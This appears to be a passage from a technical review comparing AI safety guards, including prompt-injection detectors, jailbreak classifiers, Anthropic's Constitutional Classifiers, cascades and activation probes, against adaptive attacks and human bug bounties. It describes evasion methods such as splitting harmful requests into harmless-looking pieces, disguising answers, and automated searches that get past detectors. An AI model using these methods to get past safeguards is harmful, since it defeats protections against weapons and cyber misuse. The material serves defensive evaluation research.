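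Nasr and colleagues also attacked two injection detectors that use a full language model. The first, Data Sentinel, gives a fine-tuned model a secret word to repeat, followed by the text under inspection. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the system flags the text as having hijacked it. The researchers attacked Data Sentinel with another language model, trained on its own successes and failures over 32 sessions of five attempts for each example. The attack got past the detector in every case and redirected the protected model to the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. The paper gives no refusal rate for this test.

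The second, MELON, uses more context. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless substitute, and raises an alarm if both runs lead to the same action. An action that doesn't depend on the user's request probably came from the text the agent read. Because the agent does the checking, the checker is as capable as the model it protects.

Even so, with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, as the agent, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of scenarios without information about how MELON worked and in 95% with it. Against PIGuard, a far smaller guard, the same search succeeded in 61% of scenarios, but the agent completed only 31% of ordinary tasks, compared with 58% under MELON and 57% with no guard. These figures don't show which guard would do better at an equal refusal rate.

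Reading a model's internals doesn't reliably detect injections either. Attention Tracker, which Jia and colleagues tested alongside Prompt Guard, checks whether a model's attention shifts from the user's instruction to an instruction in the incoming text. They used it with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. In the static test, it flagged no clean texts and missed no injections in the first set, but it missed 69% of injections in the second.

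The researchers then used white-box access to search for injections that would evade the detector and still make the model follow them. The miss rate rose to between 66% and 96% on the first set, depending on how much of the injected text they could change, and to 100% on the second. They attacked only 50 examples from the first set and 25 from the second, so these percentages are rough.

All three systems look for one particular sign of an injection, which the attacker can learn to avoid. None is a large classifier trained to judge the user's request, the untrusted text and the agent's planned action together. Such a guard should do better when the context reveals the attack. But an attacker can make the malicious action look like a necessary part of the user's task, and some facts, such as whether the company has the policy that an injected note describes, may not appear in what the guard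 reads.

### The same attacks on a small detector and on LLM guards

In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the same three jailbreak attacks against the first Prompt Guard and several LLM guards, all rivals to their own guard, SelfGrader. SelfGrader has a language model grade each prompt from 0 to 100, once for danger and once for harmlessness. That model is normally the one being protected, in this case Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

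The attacks were TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming, which Wang and colleagues had used earlier with the same protected model. LLM-Fuzzer had the same limit of 200 queries, and TAP could search up to five levels of rewritten prompts. The paper gives no comparable limit for X-Teaming's conversations.

Like Wang and colleagues, they report the share of attack prompts that get past the guard (the pass rate) separately from the attack success rate for the whole system. The table gives the pass rate first, then the attack success rate. The refusal rate is averaged over four sets of harmless prompts, covering mathematics, coding, general instructions and requests that only look toxic.

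| Input guard | TAP | LLM-Fuzzer | X-Teaming | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 14% | – / 49% | – / 91% | – |
| Prompt Guard (86M) | 93% / 14% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.9% |
| Llama Guard (7B) | 46% / 14% | 56% / 38% | 81% / 77% | 1.4% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 8% / 2% | 0% / 0% | Out of memory | 1.5% |
| GuardReasoner | 7% / 3% | 1% / 0% | 65% / 64% | 2.8% |
| SelfGrader (8B) | 20% / 6% | 5% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 1.9% |

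The small detector has an average attack success rate of 4.7%, much lower than most of the larger guards. The rate is 43% for Llama Guard and 22% for GuardReasoner, an LLM guard that reasons before giving a verdict. Most of the small detector's advantage comes from its X-Teaming figure, which there is good reason to doubt because Wang and colleagues found that every X-Teaming conversation got past the same detector.

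Zhang and colleagues' own results on another multi-turn attack, ActorAttack, are also inconsistent. They gave every guard the same fixed set of queries, so the choice of protected model should not have affected an input guard's verdicts. But Prompt Guard's pass rate was 0% with one protected model, 41% with another and at least 97% with the other two. Perhaps they passed the conversations to Prompt Guard differently for different models.

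Without the multi-turn attack, the order is the same as in Wang and colleagues' tests, with WildGuard ahead of Prompt Guard and Llama Guard last. WildGuard's refusal rate on the harmless prompts that look toxic is unclear, because the paper reports 3.1% in one experiment and 11.7% in two others. This rate, too, should not depend on the protected model.

The TAP results also show why a pass rate can mislead. Llama Guard blocked 54% of the prompts, but the attack still succeeded on 14% of requests, the same rate as with no guard. The protected model would apparently have refused the blocked prompts anyway.

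It isn't clear how much these attacks adapted to the guards. One part of the paper says they used feedback from both the guard and the protected model, but the description of the attack settings mentions only the protected model. An attacker who can't tell that the guard blocked a prompt may waste queries revising it for the protected model, which never received it.

A second experiment attacked the guards directly. The researchers searched for a suffix that would push each guard towards the word or number it uses to allow a prompt, then added it to 1,000 published jailbreaks. They tested Llama Guard, SelfGrader and another LLM guard, but no small detector. Llama Guard let through 56% of the original prompts but only 47% of those with the suffix, so a real attacker would have left the suffix off.

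Zhang and colleagues suggest that the long instructions around the prompt dilute the suffix's effect. The search may also have been weak, because Howe and colleagues found that suffixes tailored to each text could fool classifiers of many sizes.

The suffix was poorly suited to attacking SelfGrader. It was chosen to produce a 0, which means safe when SelfGrader grades danger but unsafe when it grades harmlessness. If the suffix pushed both grades to 0, they would cancel out and leave the combined score exactly on the threshold. SelfGrader blocked every prompt in this test, but an attack on the combined score would have been a harder test. Researchers who compare their own guard with others have little incentive to look for such an attack.

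### How the number of attempts changes the result

Guards that look equally strong after ten attempts can perform very differently after 500. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes black-box campaigns of 500 rounds in which the strongest defences that relied on a model resisted attack for 247 to 277 rounds, then failed almost completely. They would have appeared secure in a test that stopped after 200 rounds. An output filter in the same study leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, so sustained attack doesn't defeat every defence. However, finding protected information in an answer may be much easier than recognising a malicious instruction among ordinary ones.

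The success rate for one attempt is also a poor guide to the rate for many. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. An adaptive attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate after n attempts would be

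1 − (1 − 0.047)^n,

or 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The measured rate is far lower at a hundred, which suggests that some targets are much harder to break than others. A tester therefore has to measure the success rate at each budget instead of calculating it from the first attempt.

### The missing experiment

A limited search found no 2026 study that attacks small detectors and LLM guards with equal budgets and varies only the guards' size. *SelfGrader* uses the same attacks on both types of guard, but the guards differ in training, purpose and refusal rate. *Prompt Overflow* includes two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 but no LLM guard. A fair experiment would need to combine the controlled training of Howe and colleagues with attacks as strong as those of Nasr and colleagues.

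The experiment would start with one family of models, ranging from about 20 million to over 10 billion parameters, so that all the guards share an architecture and pretraining data. Pythia covers roughly this range. The researchers would train every guard on the same task with the same examples, and give each the same amount of text, including the user's request and the agent's planned action. They would choose the best training settings for each size and train several copies, since one copy might be unusually weak.

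They would then set every guard's threshold to give the same refusal rate, as McKenzie and colleagues did at 15%. A more practical rate, such as 0.5%, requires a large sample of benign traffic. For a refusal rate r measured on n harmless prompts, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(r(1 − r) / n).

Measuring a 0.5% refusal rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 harmless prompts. With only 1,000, the margin would be about 0.4 points, and two guards that seemed to have the same rate could refuse very different shares of real traffic.

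Every guard would protect the same model. The attacker would start afresh against each guard, with the same number of queries and the same feedback. One version of the test could show the attacker the guard's score and another only whether the guard blocked the text, because a larger guard might lose its advantage when the attacker sees more. The researchers would count queries instead of computation, since queries are what limit an attacker on a hosted guard.

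Human attackers should take part as well, since they beat the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' competition. They would have to attack the guards in random order, so that practice on a guard of one size didn't make the next look weaker. Paying them for each success, as in a bug bounty, would encourage them to try equally hard against every guard.

The main result would be the number of queries it takes to break half of all the targets. Targets that survive the whole budget must stay in this calculation, unlike in the medians that Nasr and colleagues report. If Q is that number of queries and N is the guard's parameter count, the researchers could test whether the results fit

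Q = k · N^β,

where k is a constant and β measures the benefit of size. If β is 0, a larger guard is no harder to break. If β is 0.3, a guard 1,000 times as large takes about eight times as many queries to break. The operator could then compare that gain with the extra cost of running the larger guard on every request.

Adversarial training could change β, so the researchers would need to repeat the test on guards trained against the search. They could also repeat it with the user's request and the agent's planned action removed from the guards' input. Comparing results with and without this context would show whether a larger guard benefits from its size alone or only when it has enough context, and whether a guard of 20 million parameters can use the context at all.

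## Human red-teaming of classifiers built from frontier models

Anthropic has run several bug bounties that pay people to get past its Constitutional Classifiers, which are built from the company's own frontier models. Participants can adapt their attacks and make many more queries than the 800 per scenario in the AgentDojo tests. The results show how well a large guard holds up against determined people, but not whether a small detector would have done worse, because no bounty included one.

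### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma and colleagues generated the training examples from their constitution, which lists both permitted and restricted topics. For chemical weapons, for example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but restricts purifying certain chemicals. They found the permitted list essential for limiting false alarms. A classifier trained only on harmful chemistry might learn to flag all chemistry.

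A language model removes refusals from the generated answers, since a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the constitution and generates new data.

The researchers also give a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and ask it to invent new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones. This differs somewhat from the adversarial training that Howe and colleagues used, because the language model doesn't search for errors in the current classifier. People did some of that searching, and the team adapted its classifiers when it noticed weaknesses during development.

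The output classifier produces a number z after each token, and σ(z) is its running estimate that the answer will prove harmful. Learning from the latest estimate alone gives every token a say in training and keeps training stable. Learning from the highest estimate so far matches how the system works in use, but only the highest-scoring token then affects training, which can become unstable. Sharma and colleagues blend the two:

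p = (1 − ω) · σ(z_T′) + ω · max σ(z_τ), with the maximum taken over all τ ≤ T′.

T′ is the current position in the text. The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training. Suppose the estimates for the first three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The blend at the third token is then 0.2 at the start of training, 0.45 when ω is one half, and 0.7 at the end.

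### The first bug bounty

The first bounty tested a prototype whose input and output classifiers were both fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. The classifiers were therefore about as capable as the model, so an attacker had little of the capability gap that the theoretical arguments rely on.

Anthropic recruited participants through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. About 800 people applied, 405 received invitations and an estimated 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants worked for 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. This estimate may be too high because the researchers calibrated it with participants' own reports.

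Participants had black-box access and a description of the system's architecture. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the top prize of $15,000 was for a single strategy that got answers to all ten. To grade the answers, the researchers had models without safety training answer each question and built a rubric of key points from their answers. A participant's answer passed if it scored at least half as high as those models' average answer. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed, which is feedback that a real attacker without expertise would not have.

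None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. By a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. Four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest, so the choice of questions greatly affects how strong a guard looks.

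Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than weaknesses in the guard. Some participants asked a milder question whose answer shared key points with the dangerous one. Others elicited very long answers, which earned points through sheer volume. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. If so, the scores also understate how well the guard performed.

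One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the text. Sharma and colleagues don't count this against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would still have received the text.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A guard that refuses this much can block almost any question that comes near a weapon, so the red-teaming result is weak evidence about a guard that people would be willing to use.

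Sharma and colleagues later trained improved classifiers on the same subjects, and these refused about 1.74% of production traffic. They compared several set-ups on a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safeguards, 14% for one with safety training, 2% with the prototype's input classifier added and 0.5% with both of its classifiers. The improved classifiers let through even fewer attacks. The rate without safeguards was probably low because participants had changed the questions until even a model without safeguards gave a harmless answer. The test was also static for the improved classifiers, since participants had aimed their attacks at the prototype.

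The bounty also set a much higher standard for success than the prompt-injection competition that Nasr and colleagues describe, where an injection counted if it worked in one scenario. By the competition's standard, participants broke the prototype many times, because every question had at least four reports that answered it. The absence of a universal jailbreak in the bounty, compared with hundreds of successful injections in the competition, is therefore not evidence that large guards are stronger than small ones.

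Sharma and colleagues defend the higher standard by pointing out that a weapons project has many steps. If an attacker gets a detailed answer to each of N steps with probability 0.6, roughly the best participant's record, the chance of getting all of them is

0.6^N,

or about 0.6% for ten steps. They call their model illustrative, and it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker who can keep trying on the steps that fail would do better than the formula suggests.

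### One universal jailbreak in a public demo

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a classifier-guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues count 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four strategies universal and another borderline, because the borderline one needed parts of an answer supplied in advance and had to be changed for some of the questions. The four winners shared $55,000. The published results don't include a refusal rate for the classifiers used in the demo.

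Anthropic's demo was easier to beat than a deployed system in two respects. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to judge unaided. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a real operator could investigate users who kept setting them off or retrain the classifiers on those users' attacks.

The demo's one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours doesn't differ much from none in 4,720. If such jailbreaks turned up at random at the demo's rate, 4,720 hours would produce none about 28% of the time. But the rate probably wasn't constant. All four successes came at the end of the week, which suggests that participants built on what they had learned, or that the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day drew more effort. A guard that lasts five days may not last seven, so the length of a campaign matters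 as much as the total hours.

### Harmful requests in pieces, answers in disguise

The follow-up paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of weakness that Anthropic found by continuing to attack its own classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces scattered through a longer text, and the protected model puts them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for example by using innocent names for dangerous things.

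A guard that checks only the answer lacks context, as does an injection detector that checks only a calendar entry. The request shows how the answer is disguised, but the input classifier checks the request without the answer.

An exchange classifier first checks the request alone, then checks the answer alongside the request, in batches of tokens as the protected model writes the answer. Sharma and colleagues found that this often exposed reconstruction attacks too. The pieces look harmless until the model starts to reassemble them, and the reassembled text tends to resemble the ciphers that the classifier was trained to block.

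Sharma and colleagues didn't train a new classifier to judge exchanges. They gave their ordinary input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the answer as well as the prompt. That suggests the benefit came from the extra context, but the size of the guard changed too. The older system used a smaller internal model to classify answers, while the new one used a model of Haiku's size, so the guards needed about 50% more compute. An exchange classifier built from the smaller model would have helped to separate the two effects, but they didn't test one on its own with human red-teamers.

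### What disguise costs the attacker

A model that has to decode a scrambled question and disguise its answer has less capacity left for the question itself. Sharma and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

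Guessing among four options would score about 25%. The model kept about 15% of its advantage over that baseline under the more damaging attack and about half under the other. An attacker who gets past the guard this way may receive a wrong answer, and one without expertise may not notice the error. The rubrics may miss some of this loss because they measure whether an answer contains expected points, not whether a procedure would work.

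The difference between the two attacks worries Sharma and colleagues because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce the model's ability less. Neither attack used a disguise whose meaning depends on the request, which is the kind an exchange classifier is best placed to catch, so the results don't show how much ability is lost under that kind. A more capable protected model might lose less ability under the same disguise, so a guard that relied on disguises ruining the answer could become less effective after a model upgrade.

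### Vulnerabilities in four systems

Sharma and colleagues tested four systems with human red-teamers. The oldest has separate input and output classifiers, the second has a single exchange classifier, and the third is a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The fourth, the production system, uses an activation probe to select which exchanges a larger classifier checks. Each system refused less than 0.1% of production traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype.

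Participants again had black-box access and eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table gives the published counts, with rates and 95% intervals calculated from them.

| System | Protected model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
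|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals assume that vulnerabilities turn up at random at a constant rate. If μ is the number expected in a campaign, the chance of finding exactly k is then given by the Poisson formula,

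e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!.

The lower limit is the μ at which the observed count or a higher one would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the μ at which the observed count or a lower one would occur that often. For a single vulnerability, the limits are 0.025 and 5.57. Dividing them by 0.198 million queries gives the production system's interval.

All four intervals overlap. A true rate of 15 per million would fit every system in the table, so the ranking is only suggestive.

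Intervals can overlap even when two rates differ, so comparing the systems directly helps. Participants found 15 vulnerabilities in total in the exchange classifier and the older pair of classifiers. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 about 25% of the time, given its share of the queries. The same calculation for the production system and the older pair gives 15%. The three newer systems, which all judge the request and answer together, had a total of 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A result this favourable would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. This is some evidence that the newer designs are stronger, but grouping the systems after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

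These figures understate the uncertainty. Vulnerabilities aren't found independently, because one skilled participant may find several, and one good idea may lead to many variants. The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. The production campaign took an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 queries an hour, so some participants probably used scripts. A thousand automatic variations of one prompt raise the query count, and so lower the number of vulnerabilities found per query, but they test the guard less than a thousand separate ideas would.

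The protected model also differed between campaigns, as the table shows. Sharma and colleagues don't expect this to matter much for the exchange classifier, because their earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. A newer model might refuse more attacks by itself or be better at following a complicated disguise, which would push the count in opposite directions.

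When testing the cascade and the production system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, for practice. It also let participants send queries without using up their credits. It raised the maximum bounty to $35,000, paying more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The practice questions should help attackers, but the new bounties gave them less reason to report an attack that answered six or seven questions. Such attacks still count as high-risk vulnerabilities, so fewer reports of them would lower the count even if the guard were no stronger.

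The evidence of a difference is weakest between the cascade and the production system, which shared these newer rules. If the two were equally vulnerable, the production system would still have had at most one of the six vulnerabilities found across both about half the time by chance.

Sharma and colleagues also compare how long participants reported taking to find an attack. The one vulnerability found in the production system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest discovery in any other system. This comparison favours systems with few discoveries, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery. The five discoveries in the cascade took an average of 33 hours.

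### Universal jailbreaks inside and outside the bounties

Four of the 13 attacks on the older classifiers got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, after an average of 27 hours each. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, after 100 hours. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions only one universal jailbreak of the first generation, apparently the one from the public demo. It omits the four in the follow-up paper, perhaps because Anthropic regards them as attacks on a later implementation.

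Sharma and colleagues report that no attack on the cascade in the bounty answered all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. This may be a stricter standard for a successful attack than the half-detail standard they use for the other systems. They add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The abstract in the paper's ICLR 2026 listing, which presents the cascade as the production-grade system, gives only the bounty result, so a reader of that abstract would think nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it.

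The bounty for the production system produced no universal jailbreak, even at the half-detail standard, and Anthropic states that nobody has yet discovered one. But the bounty's 1,736 hours were less than half the effort that went into the public demo. At the demo's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a campaign of that length would have about a 63% chance of finding none. Sharma and colleagues thank the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but they don't say who broke the cascade or whether the same people had as long to attack the production system. The experts' success against the cascade suggests that they might break its successor too, given enough time.

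### Developers' claims and outside findings

Outsiders attacked the classifiers, but Anthropic designed, ran and graded the bounties, and chose the questions, the standard of success and when to stop. The results are therefore a developer's claims about its own product, though the company deserves credit for publishing the failures.

OpenAI's recent figures are less informative about guards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training of the model itself. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's main jailbreak evaluations attack the model directly, without the classifiers used in production. OpenAI says these classifiers make jailbreaks much harder, but those evaluations can't measure how much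 harder.

Much of the outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems before and after release. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic acknowledges in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that government testers used an automated system to turn a weaker attack on its safeguards into an effective universal jailbreak. Although outside testers made this finding, the account cited here is Anthropic's own.

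UK AISI also broke OpenAI's safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports a time of about six hours, and adds that the same team used automated help to get past the safeguards of another, unnamed system.

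The thousands of hours spent in Anthropic's bounties are the combined total for all participants, including those who found nothing, so they aren't directly comparable to the UK team's six hours. The 27 to 100 hours that participants reported for individual universal jailbreaks are a closer comparison. But the UK team consists of specialists, its test covered hacking rather than weapons of mass destruction, and the standards of success differed, so these figures don't show that Anthropic's guards are stronger than OpenAI's.

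UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* makes a better comparison, because the same institute attacked both models. The models were released six months apart, and one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so safeguards can make attacks much harder without making them impossible. The 40-fold difference can't be attributed to larger guards, because the models' own training and the design of their safeguards may also have differed.

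How hard a model is to jailbreak also depends on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of UK AISI's red team, describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The speaker attributes the difference to the companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of subjects. Anthropic's bounties tested only subjects of that kind, so their results provide little evidence about how the same system would handle fraud or harassment, which its constitution has no rules for.

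## Combining small and large classifiers in one system

A developer can combine a small guard and a large one in a cascade. The small classifier checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the large one, which decides whether to block them. Two of the systems in Anthropic's bounties work this way. The older one uses a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 as its second stage. The first stage is about a third of that classifier's size and cost, and both stages judge the request and the answer together.

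The first stage can raise many false alarms, because an alarm only triggers a second check. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe this system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data, and that stage escalated about 10% of traffic. On its own, the second stage would flag only 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

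### Why the cheap stage costs the most

Suppose the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange and the first costs 1/3. Every exchange goes through the first stage and one in ten also goes through the second, so the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 · 1 = 0.433.

The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of the total compute, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. It uses a third as much compute per exchange as the second stage but handles ten times as many exchanges.

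This limits how much compute a cascade of two language models can save. Halving the share of escalated traffic would cut total compute by only about 12%. Even with no escalation, the system would use a third as much compute as running the large classifier on everything. To save much more, the developer needs a first stage that uses far less compute.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than Anthropic's earlier exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction came from the cascade. The new second-stage classifier already used a third as much compute as the old one, largely because Anthropic had made the surrounding software more efficient. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 calculated above. Rounding in the published figures may explain part of the gap.

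### Attacks that never reach the second stage

Let m₁ be the share of attacks that the first stage misses and m₂ the share that the second stage would miss. An attack gets through the cascade if the first stage misses it, or if the first stage catches it and the second clears it. If the two stages make independent errors, the cascade misses

m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂.

The developer could instead run both guards on all traffic and let either one block. An attack then has to get past both, so this parallel pair misses

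m₁m₂.

Suppose the large guard misses 5% of attacks and the small one misses 2%. The cascade then misses 6.9% and the parallel pair misses 0.1%. If an attacker learns to fool the small guard 60% of the time, while the large one still misses 5%, the cascade misses 62% and the parallel pair misses 3%.

A cascade cannot catch an attack that its first stage misses, however good the second stage is. The router in RouteGuard has the same weakness, because a text it clears never reaches a specialist. The automated search of Nasr and colleagues got injections past Prompt Guard 2 in 94% of scenarios. If that detector had been the first stage of a cascade, with the same threshold, those injections would not have reached the second stage.

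A cascade built for another task shows the same loss even without an attacker. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes a system that looks for psychological risks in conversations with language models. A simple first stage sent 27% of cases to a language model. The cascade had the best precision and F1 score of the systems tested, but the language model alone found the largest share of the risks.

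The cascade refuses fewer benign requests than the parallel pair. If a first stage that flags 10% of traffic could block by itself, it would refuse close to 10% of benign requests. In a cascade, the second stage clears nearly all of them. To cut a parallel pair's refusal rate to 0.1%, the operator would have to raise the small guard's threshold until it flagged about a hundredth as much traffic, and the guard would then miss more attacks. The comparison above holds m₁ fixed, so it makes the parallel pair look better than it would be at an equal refusal rate.

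The same reasoning supports using a small first stage. A small guard that misses many attacks when it can flag only 0.1% of traffic may miss very few when it can flag 10%. How well this works against an adaptive attacker depends on how far the attacker can lower the small guard's score. Cunningham and colleagues don't publish the first stage's miss rate, so the formula can't give a figure for their system.

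### When both guards miss the same attacks

Guards seldom make independent errors. Some attacks are harder than others for any guard to recognise, and guards with the same training data are likely to have the same gaps. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share of attacks that two guards both miss:

J = m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two guards' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and positive if the guards tend to miss the same attacks.

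The parallel pair's miss rate is J, and the cascade's is m₁ + m₂ − J, where subtracting J avoids counting attacks that both stages miss twice. Overlapping errors therefore hurt the pair but slightly help the cascade, because the second stage's errors don't matter on attacks that the first stage has already let through. The table shows the possible range when the large guard misses 5% of attacks.

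| Small guard misses | Arrangement | No shared misses | Independent misses | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Cascade | 7% | 6.9% | 5% |
| 2% | Parallel pair | 0% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 60% | Cascade | 65% | 62% | 60% |
| 60% | Parallel pair | 0% | 3% | 5% |

A developer who assumes that the two classifiers' misses are independent could underestimate the pair's miss rate by a factor of 20. The assumption affects the cascade's figures much less, because the cascade misses every attack that its first stage misses.

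Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks miss the same dangerous actions, using 560 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a company's database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Together they missed 5.2%, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own but only 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

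A guard that needs little compute and works differently may therefore add more protection than a second language model. However, Yang's test had no adaptive attacker, and the rules' developers had tuned them on most of the test data. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in the rest of the data. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

An adaptive attacker can also search for prompts that both guards miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that attacking two guards separately can't show how often both would miss the same prompt, and that neither measurement predicts how well an attack on the assembled system would do. They built a stack of seven safeguards for an older open model. Wherever their data could detect a difference, attacks on the assembled safeguards succeeded more often than predicted from the separate measurements. The stack also refused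 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%.

### A probe on the protected model

Anthropic's production system replaces the costly first stage with an activation probe. As the protected model processes a token, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers, its activations. Cunningham and colleagues join the vectors from all layers into one long vector, ψₜ for token t, and calculate

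zₜ = w · ψₜ + b and pₜ = σ(zₜ).

The probe learns only the weights w and the constant b. As in the small detectors, a classification head turns a vector into a score, but here the vector comes from the protected model, which has to compute it anyway to write its answer.

One odd token can produce a high score by accident, and a single alarm stops the answer. In training, the researchers therefore average the scores over the last M = 16 tokens:

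z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, which still indicates harmless text. Several suspicious tokens in a row would raise it above zero. In use, the system keeps a running average weighted toward recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

The training labels cause another problem, because each label describes a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one goes on to something dangerous. The shared opening has the label "harmful" in one and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary training would push the probe towards an estimate of 0.5 for text that is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by the probe's own score:

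L = Σ aₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ).

BCE is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, y is the label, and the sums run over all positions in the text. If a harmful exchange has just two positions, an opening that scores −3 and a later passage that scores 3, the opening receives about 0.25% of the weight, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for calling it harmless. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm receives nearly all the weight, which suits a guard that can't take back an alarm.

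The probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's Gemma 3 27B, using figures of 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, or

2 · 46 · 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A probe with about 188,000 weights has less than a hundredth of the parameters in the backbone of the smallest Prompt Guard. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe.

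### Borrowed representations

Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with the two classifiers from the older cascade. The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. Each guard's threshold gave a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, and an attack counted as successful if the answer was harmful and the guard never flagged it.

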